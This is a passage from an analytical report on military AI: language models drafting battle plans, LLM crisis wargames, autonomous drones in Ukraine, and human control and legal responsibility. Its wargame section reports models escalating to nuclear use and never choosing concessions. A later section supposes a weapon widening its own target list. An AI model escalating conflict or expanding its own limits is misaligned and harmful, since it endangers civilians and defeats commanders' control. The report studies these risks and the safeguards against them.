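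Lewis thinks checking the results after an attack is more important than settling whether a person or a machine should decide. Without such checks, an army can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. An army could also test its reviewers beforehand by planting known errors in the list during exercises. If they caught 16 out of 20, the 80 per cent in the illustration would be a fair first estimate for errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to include some that look correct in every file the reviewers normally open, since more careful reading won't catch those.

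## How well do machines plan and direct operations?

Choosing a target is one decision within a plan, and AI can now draft the whole plan. An army that lets it do so moves towards high role-exchange, in which a machine does much of the work of a commander and staff. There is much more public evidence on how well machines draft plans than on how well they run operations, and most of the evidence comes from exercises.

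### From an order to a plan

Suppose the general who has to capture the airfield uses software to plan the operation. The software needs an objective (hold the airfield by Friday), a list of forces with their ranges, fuel and ammunition, and a map of the enemy's known positions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes one sequence for turning these into a plan. A language model reads the written order and extracts both the stated and the implied tasks. For example, the order may not mention the twelve radars, but aircraft can't reach the airfield until someone deals with them. The software then develops several alternative plans, called courses of action, simulates each one, and compares them on measures such as losses or time.

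The US Air Force divides the middle of this process into three functions, as Henley explains in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One tool recommends what to do about a target, such as bombing a radar or jamming it. A second ranks the aircraft and weapons that could carry out the recommendation. A third adds the support the attack needs, such as refuelling.

If any of three weapons could attack each of the twelve radars, there are 3¹², or 531,441, ways to assign weapons to radars, even without considering routes or timing. Software can discard the combinations that break a limit, such as an aircraft's range, and show the general only the few it ranks highest.

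People can check the work between steps. The list of tasks and assumptions is short enough to compare with the original order. Later, a logistics officer can check that the aircraft have enough fuel, and an intelligence officer can ask what the simulation assumed about the enemy. The first check is probably the most valuable, because an early mistake carries into every later step. If the software took "capture the airfield" to mean "put the airfield out of action", every plan would wreck the runway the army needs, and the simulation would give the most destructive plans the best scores.

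### Understanding the problem

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this first step, which planners call mission analysis. Military planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some unconfirmed or contradictory. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

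The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 per cent when the model had to infer it. The models were particularly weak at anticipating what a commander would still need to know (31 per cent) and which decisions lay ahead (38 per cent). In a brief on a crisis over Cuba, one model listed the regime's weaknesses and called for the release of evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

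About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to find by reading a brief because every sentence in it may be true. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so these scores don't show that models are worse than one. A planning team takes a week or more to write a brief. Planners also disagree about quality. When four of them graded the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the Pentagon. If anything, that makes the modest scores more credible.

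The test included recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though newer versions of several have appeared since. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help. A content filter also cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence in every brief for one crisis and in four of the five for another. A headquarters that relied on such a model could lose its planning tool just as a crisis began.

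### The Air Force experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They compared how well officers solved planning problems with and without AI tools. Six companies and one military team built the tools for the second and third experiments.

| Experiment | Problem | Officers | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
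| DASH 1 | Battle-management decisions | Baseline | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than officers |
| DASH 2 | Match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Official accounts differ |
| DASH 3 | Problems that combine air, space, sea and cyber operations | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Officers' plans 48% viable, best tool's 97% |

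*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude's figures for DASH 2, which imply that the software was about 400 times as fast as humans. But the general also said that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and he expected to need a human in the loop to catch them for the foreseeable future.

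The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true if the officers' plans were often unworkable too. The release reports that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 per cent validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and an officer would need 100 hours to review all 6,000 at one minute each.

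Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in the third experiment the best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable", against 48 per cent for the officers'. The release gives no average for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the officers unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations best, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, but some forgot it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

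The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused the kind of error General Claude described in DASH 2. People introduced weather problems by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had learned to choose sensors for bad weather.

A "viable" plan can still be unwise, such as a plan to bomb a bridge that the army will need the next day. Drafting courses of action was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The experiments are good evidence that software can draft tactical options quickly when people have defined the problem and prepared the data. That division of work is near the low end of Pritchard's role-exchange scale.

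Other projects are more ambitious. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that the US commands for the Pacific and Europe have piloted for wargaming and theatre-level planning. In May 2026 the Air Force linked its tools so that each could pass its results to the next. According to Ohlund, later experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be a better test of operational planning.

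### Wargames with an AI on the staff

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes two US Army War College games from July 2025 in which a planning team could consult an AI. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in at least the first game described here.

In a game about the Pacific, the organisers first discouraged the team from using the AI. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked the AI for a plan. The plan looked sound, and the players took thirty minutes to notice that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying "The machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This looks like automation bias combined with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

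In the other game, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention. The students' final policy was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI inherently cannot reason abductively, by which they mean infer something useful about an unprecedented situation. The Taiwan case is weak support for such a broad claim, and they themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. In *MA-Bench*, newer models drew about a third of the inferences that planners wanted, which is poor but well above zero. The anchoring is more worrying than the missed inference, because people may check a better model's plans even less, as they may with target lists.

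### Language models in simulated crises

An AI that redesigns a campaign also has to judge how the enemy will react. Pritchard worried about escalation, which researchers have studied by having language models act for states in imaginary crises.

The first well-known studies appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that every model escalated at first and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation* also covers a later benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated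 far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so escalation already varied greatly between models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident was told about it.

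At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. Still, a model that a headquarters has tested only in exercises without deadlines might behave differently under one.

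Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of responses, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. In the questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

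Repetition explains part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one use would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45 per cent

This is still far below 95 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, under which the sides reacted to each other and could lose outright, and from differences between the models. A low rate on single questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will stay restrained through a long crisis.

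The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A staff that asked only once might mistake a chance result for considered advice. Asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement. People might disagree just as much, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

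The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate.

Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, the newer models in *MA-Bench*, so the results can't establish whether newer models are more restrained. A model could plan better without being more restrained.

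### What changes for the commander

A general can judge some parts of a plan that no one on the staff could have written. Checking that the tankers carry enough fuel, for example, takes less skill than designing the attack. But subtle errors take expertise to find, and to notice an omission the general has to think of something the plan leaves out. It would help the general to list what a good plan must contain before reading the machine's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI.

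The published DASH 3 results compare how well officers and software wrote plans, but they don't include how often officers recognised the software's bad plans. That figure matters more if a human is to make the final decision. An officer who writes a workable plan only half the time might still be good at spotting a bad one.

That ability may depend on practice. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that officers who routinely leave their thinking to machines will lose judgement that takes a career to build. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and could not have done so in a few games. An army could test it by having one group of staffs use AI for a year while another works without it, then having both plan the same operation without AI. Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to stop using the AI whenever they feel their understanding slipping, but the Pacific team's lost half hour suggests that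 people may not notice this in time.

A commander can also keep full legal authority while carrying out a machine's design, much as in the "minotaur" teams that Sparrow and Henschke describe. Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible combination of effects and give the right commander a "menu of decisions". If the commander rejects every option, human staff officers can start again with a different idea, but if they no longer draft plans, the commander has to ask the same software for more options.

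Supporters of these tools expect them to improve human judgement by taking over routine work. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses hypothetical cases to argue that machines can sort information and propose responses while people decide what matters and whether to use force. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment as a sceptic, found that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. After a 2026 experiment, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that data and observation supported the idea that a well-designed team can free an operator's "cognitive resources". The release that quotes her, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no measurements.

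The argument is strongest for work that nobody needs to do by hand. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, who believes automatic target recognition has greatly reduced analysts' workload. Damchik also says that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", because analysis is partly an art. His claim is too strong if it means AI can't analyse anything, but it suggests that the Army still relies on people to decide what the intelligence means.

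Saving time doesn't guarantee that people spend it on judgement. In the May 2026 experiment, Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each tasking, with no extra time to think about it. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but that the number of available decisions is growing "faster and faster". Commanders will gain time for judgement only if someone limits how many plans they are expected to approve.

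### What exercises leave out

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. He hopes AI can help by imitating individual commanders and operators, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). But China has not recently fought a major regional war, so analysts have little evidence for judging whether an imitation of a Chinese commander is accurate.

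*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates plans, tests them under pressure in a simulation and uses the results as feedback to improve the plans. This can catch real mistakes, such as sending aircraft beyond their fuel range, but it can also favour plans that exploit the simulation's errors. For example, if the enemy takes four hours to repair a radar in the simulation but its real crews have learned to do it in one, the software may select a plan that sends aircraft through a gap in radar coverage that will already have closed.

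Exercises are better at exposing bad plans than at proving that a plan is good. Players know that no one will die and that the game will end on time, and Payne's models were playing for fictional states under rules that declared a winner. A real enemy can study the software, feed it false reports and change tactics after the first attack. Exercises could include some of this by giving the opposing team access to the planning tool beforehand and rewarding the team for making the tool fail.

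## What controls a machine when no one approves each action?

For decades, some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot, and some drones in Ukraine can now attack this way. People still control these weapons, mostly through decisions they make before the attack.

### Weapons that already work this way

| Weapon | What people decide, and when | What the machine selects |
|---|---|---|
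| Close-in ship gun, such as Phalanx or Goalkeeper | Before a threat appears: the limits on speed and angle, and whether to switch to automatic. Afterwards: whether to stop it, if they are quick enough | Any object that fits the limits |
| Aegis, a naval air-defence system, in automatic mode | Before a threat appears: rules for which radar tracks to attack. Afterwards: whether to stop it | The tracks that match the rules |
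| Harpy, a radar-hunting munition | Before launch: the search area and the type of radar | One radar of that type |
| Drone that steers itself over the last stretch | Shortly before impact: the particular vehicle or building | Nothing new, since it follows the object the pilot chose |
| Hornet drone hunting along a road | Before launch: the stretch of road and the type of vehicle. Before impact, under one unit's policy: whether to strike | A vehicle to attack |
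| Russian drone used in Zaporizhzhia | Before launch: the petrol station | An object at the station, probably a propane tank |

Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes the logic of automatic defences as binary. A missile-defence system can respond by itself within set limits if all its parts show green when a threat appears, and the same input always produces the same output. Scherrenburg sees a risk in circumstances nobody foresaw when setting the limits. One example is a friendly jet that happens to fit a gun's target profile.

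### Finishing an attack in Ukraine

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is last-stretch guidance, which begins only after a pilot has chosen the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) describes a camera and a small computer added alongside a drone's ordinary electronics. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the picture. Better ones recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking a lorry that passes behind trees. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) reports that one such module, the TFL-1, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres.

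Autonomous navigation seems to help a great deal. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success, or about eight at 12 per cent and between one and two at 75 per cent. This fits the report's other finding that one or two drones can now do what previously took eight or nine.

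These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, who have some reason to be optimistic. The study also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. A pilot named Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over uneven ground.

AI-enhanced drones were also rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, about half a per cent of the total.

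### Hunting along a road

The Hornet, an American-made drone that crashes into its target, has software that can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained how his unit uses it. Commanders divide a road among several units, and intelligence staff say which vehicles and cargo matter most. The units then send drones to their sections in "hunting mode".

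The officer said corps policy nevertheless reserves the decision "exclusively" for the operator, although he had just said a person "usually" makes it. In April, United24 Media, citing the German newspaper *Bild*, described footage that fits the policy, in which software highlights objects and an operator approves some of them. A human is in the loop here because the unit wants one there, and the same drone could attack without approval if the unit decided otherwise.

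Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source, who gave no hit rate. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts identified in May. Dividing one number by the other would not give a hit rate, because they cover different months and areas, and analysts can count only the strikes they find evidence of.

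The deputy commander of one Hornet unit told NV that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. The unit attributes this to several factors, including the drone itself, so the sevenfold increase can't be credited to the AI alone. The figure also doesn't show how many strikes hit the wrong target. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, but doesn't specify whether the software or an operator made the change.

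### Claims of full autonomy

The best-documented claim that a drone chose its own target concerns a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick a target, most likely a propane tank. It crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

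According to the evidence in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside that cost a few hundred dollars each. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see its stored terrain images and the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

The missing antenna is good evidence that no one could stop the drone after launch. The evidence that the drone chose a target is weaker, because it depends on what Ukrainian officials say they found in the code, and the newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of other drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports only that experts "believe" no human was in the loop. Even by the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station, and the drone chose among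 objects a few metres apart.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in a mid-2024 test near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. The story came out in June 2026, and Ukraine has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The CSIS study, published several months after the supposed test, found no full autonomy on the battlefield, but its researchers could easily have missed one secret trial.

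Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have done so, because "autonomous guidance" often means only that a drone navigates by itself. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that do this by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures.

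### Limits set before launch

An army that no longer approves each attack can still restrict the type of target, the area, the time and the number of strikes. These limits can work without a radio link, so jamming doesn't disable them.

A limit on target type depends on how well the software can tell targets apart. A lorry taking fuel to an army looks much like one taking fuel to a hospital. The enemy can also disguise its vehicles, and Russian crews have begun painting lorries with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. If engineers loosen the software's matching criteria in response, it will find more of the painted lorries but probably also more civilian ones. The limit gives civilians no protection if the people who set it want to hit civilian objects. Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks.

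Area limits fail when a drone miscalculates its position or when civilians enter the area after launch. Time limits are meant to deal with such changes, but they are hard to keep short when drones fly long distances. The Azov officer's drones can fly up to 250 kilometres. At an assumed 120 kilometres an hour, a drone would start searching at that range more than two hours after anyone had last considered whether refugees were using the road.

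A cap on the number of strikes limits the total damage but doesn't make any one strike more accurate. A Hornet drone can strike only once, but that hardly limits an army that launches ten thousand of them.

Suppose a weapon examines 50 civilian objects on each sortie and misidentifies 1 per cent of them as targets. The expected number of false identifications is

sorties × civilian objects per sortie × error rate

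which is 0.5 for one sortie and 100 for 200 sorties. If planners halve the number of objects, by choosing an emptier road or flying during a curfew, the figure falls to 50. Halving the error rate would do the same, but a planner can usually change the road sooner than an engineer can improve the software.

A one-way drone can attack only once, so not every false identification leads to an attack. Suppose the software mistakes one in every 100 civilian objects for a target, and each sortie passes 50 civilian objects and one real target at a random point among them. If the drone attacks the first thing it identifies as a target, it would hit a civilian object in about 21 per cent of sorties, or 43 times in 200, even if it never failed to recognise the real target. With 25 civilian objects, it would do so in about 12 per cent, or 23 times in 200.

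This calculation treats each mistake as independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. If the software mistakes a certain model of milk tanker for a fuel lorry, it may do so every time. A road past a dairy would then be far more dangerous than the calculated average.

### Supervision and lost contact

A supervisor needs time to stop an attack. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software once recognised targets at about 300 metres and now does so at about one kilometre in combat, or two in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers those distances in 9, 30 and 60 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the drone's choice of target, see that it is wrong and send a command. The Azov officer likes autonomy partly because it lets a crew launch several drones at once, so the supervisor may also be watching others. In 2023 Bajak reported that experts expected people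 to end up in supervisory roles for reasons like these, especially with swarms.

An operator who receives no alarm may also assume that all is well when the link has failed. To prevent this, engineers can have the control station send a regular signal and program the drone to treat a missed signal as a loss of contact. But then anyone who can jam the signal can trigger the drone's lost-contact instructions at will.

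If those instructions are fail-safe, so that the drone turns back or lands, jamming can defeat the whole attack. A returning drone may also lead the enemy to its launch site, and one that lands intact can still explode and lets the enemy obtain its software. A fail-deadly drone, which carries on with the attack, avoids these problems, but no one can correct it. A compromise is to let the drone carry on only against a target that a person has already chosen, as Ukraine's last-stretch guidance does.

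When the link to a machine is lost, the supervisor can no longer stop the attack or tighten the machine's limits, and headquarters stops receiving video. An onboard timer or map boundary keeps working, so it makes sense to set those limits tightly enough to be acceptable without a supervisor.

### Testing

Testing can set an upper limit on the likely error rate. If software misidentifies none of 300 civilian test objects, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because software with a 1 per cent error rate would pass that test only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 objects without a mistake.

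The result holds only for objects and conditions like those in the test. Software that passed on open farmland in summer may do worse in a town under snow, and a test done before the zebra stripes appeared is weak evidence of how the software will handle painted lorries. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality, which may leave out much of what a real street contains.

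Weapons that change after approval are a further difficulty. Small Wars Journal points out that military rules are written for hardware that stays much the same for years, while a drone may get new software or a new sensor a week after approval. The Azov officer thinks everything can change in three months and wants every unit to have a laboratory for modifying its own drones. He has good reasons, but each modification could invalidate the earlier tests. One answer would be to require every new version to pass a standard set of test pictures within a day or so, including pictures that earlier versions got wrong. Engineers might then tune the software to those pictures, so someone outside the unit would have to keep adding new ones.

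### Logs

Logs help investigators only if they survive. A one-way drone destroys its memory when it hits its target, and without a link it sends back no video. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

An army could keep part of the record somewhere other than the attacking drone. The launch crew can store a copy of the software version, the map boundary and the target list. A second drone can film the strike, as one did in an Azov video the officer mentioned. If a link exists, the attacking drone can send its last few pictures before impact. These records would show that a neural network classified a milk tanker as a fuel lorry, but would not fully explain why.

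Ukraine encrypts its drone software so that Russia can't copy it, according to CSIS. Much of what the public knows about the Zaporizhzhia drone is known because Russia didn't encrypt its software. When a drone is well encrypted, only the army that launched it can read its surviving records, and that army may not want to publish them.

### Who may widen the limits?

All these limits depend on who can change them. In the Azov corps, an officer could presumably end human approval by changing a policy, since the drones can already attack without it. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that commanders under pressure may come to see removing people from the loop as a practical necessity, and that the practice may spread between units before any government has agreed to it. It recommends that the Pentagon state more clearly when commanders may remove human approval, which existing American rules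 on weapon review don't settle.

A rule could let any operator narrow a machine's limits but require a senior officer to widen them. The software could enforce this by requiring a code from headquarters, and the wider setting could expire after a few hours unless the officer renewed it. But jamming might cut the unit off from headquarters just when it had a good reason to widen the limits. If headquarters hands out codes in advance, the restriction becomes much weaker. Renewal can also become a habit, and an officer who renews a six-hour permission every six hours for a month has in effect given permission for the whole month.

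The machine may also be able to widen its own limits, for example by adding a new type of vehicle to its target list because similar ones carried fuel. An army can prevent this fairly easily by letting the software read the list but not change it. It is harder to stop what the software classifies as a "fuel lorry" from shifting when engineers retrain it on last month's strikes, some of which may have been mistakes.

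### When opposing machines react to each other

Limits that work for one side's weapons may fail when the other side's weapons respond to them. Two navies in a tense strait might each have automatic defences. If a faulty sensor on one ship reports a missile, the ship fires at it, and the other navy's system detects the launch and fires back. Each machine has followed its rules, and the crews on both sides have reason to believe the enemy fired first.

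The outcome depends largely on how strongly each side responds. If every response is half the size of the one before, one mistaken shot leads to about two shots in total and the exchange ends. If every response is one and a half times the size of the one before, the tenth response is about 58 shots. At five seconds per response, that happens 50 seconds after the mistake, probably before an admiral has understood the first report.

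Navies could program their systems never to fire more shots than they receive, or to stop after a set number of shots until a person restarts them. These limits weaken the defence against a real attack, because an enemy who knows the number can use up the allowed shots with decoys. Neither navy can easily prove to the other that its software contains such a rule.

Small Wars Journal compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The comparison explains the mechanism well but makes the problem seem easier to stop than it is, because a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, while no one can similarly halt two navies.

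There is very little direct evidence about this hazard, and no well-documented public case of opposing autonomous weapons driving each other into a larger fight. Small Wars Journal gives no example. Opposing machines meet constantly in Ukraine, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the fighting there is weak evidence on whether machines could start or widen one. Wargames between language models, such as Payne's, are also a poor guide, because the models played national leaders taking turns, not sensors reacting within seconds. The danger is plausible enough to plan for, but nobody can yet say how likely it is.

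### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano propose building human choices into the software itself. They argue that approval of a strike comes far too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They want engineers to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that shape everything the system does. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

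They borrow their mathematics from signal processing. *A*(*f*) is the machine's behaviour, sorted by how quickly it changes. Low frequencies stand for things that should stay stable, such as the purpose of the mission and the policy limits. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part, much as the controls on a stereo turn the bass up and the treble down. The simplest way to write the result is

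*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

where *S*(*f*) is what the system actually does. A drone near a village might keep its purpose at full strength while the weighting damped its freedom to chase a new vehicle.

The stereo analogy suits speed or spacing, which a system can adjust by degrees. It suits an attack less well, because a drone either strikes or doesn't, and the essay doesn't explain how the weighting becomes a yes-or-no decision. The essay also uses *S*(*f*) for two different things, the system's resulting behaviour in the text and supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption.

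SYNTHComm's diagnosis is stronger than its mathematics, since choices made in advance about roads, hours and types of vehicle may protect more civilians than a last-second veto. Naval gun crews have long made such choices. SYNTHComm tries to extend them to orders that are much harder to specify than a range of speeds.

Suppose a general wants drones to stop fuel reaching the front "without turning the villages against us". Software might score each possible attack as

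value of the target − *w* × expected civilian casualties

Suppose a fuel lorry is worth 10 points and the software expects an attack on it to cause 0.3 casualties. If *w*, the number of points subtracted per expected casualty, is 20, the score is 10 − 6 = 4 and the drone attacks. If *w* is 40, the score is 10 − 12 = −2 and it doesn't. The general never mentioned either number, so whoever picked *w* made the decision, quite possibly an engineer who has never met the general. If the software estimates 0.3 casualties when the true figure is two, the attack goes ahead even with a *w* of 30.

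A firm rule, such as never attacking within 200 metres of a school, avoids the weighing but needs a map that shows every school. Current language models could work directly from the general's order, which would reduce the need to convert it into numbers. The staff would then have to check how the model interprets "turning the villages against us", including in situations no one had thought to test.

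SYNTHComm is also not entirely clear about who may loosen the limits. Its weightings change with context, and according to the caption, influence shifts from supervisory control towards autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. The machine would therefore gain freedom when events were most confused, which is often when its assessment of the situation is least reliable. Commanders could program it to become more cautious as its uncertainty grew, but they would lose some of the speed they wanted.

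Annett and Giordano's earlier version of the proposal, from April 2026, was more cautious. It included compulsory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", decision logs that others could audit, and deeper human involvement where the risk was high. For the two navies, a checkpoint might halt automatic fire after the second exchange. The Breaking Defense essay mentions no such checkpoints and calls the standard answer, human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". The two versions are compatible if people approve a few important steps and coded limits govern the rest, but an army would need to know which steps require approval.

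The April version also defines meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, challenge or override the machine's output, either at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". On a broad reading, someone who set the weightings two years before an attack would count as meaningfully involved in it.

Annett and Giordano report no trial of SYNTHComm. They are still developing it with fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees between true and false. An army could test the central idea before the system is finished. It could give the same written order to ten staffs, have each turn it into weightings, and run all ten versions through the same 200 simulated sorties. If the drones attacked very different vehicles, their choice of targets would depend more on the staffs' interpretations than on the general's intent.

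## Who is responsible when no one approved the attack?

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states. If a drone attacks the wrong object without anyone's approval, responsibility has to rest with the people who built, bought and launched it, or with the state they served.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapons and tactics that endanger civilians least, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

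None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because no one makes a legal judgement after that. In the ICRC's view, the rules require that person to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

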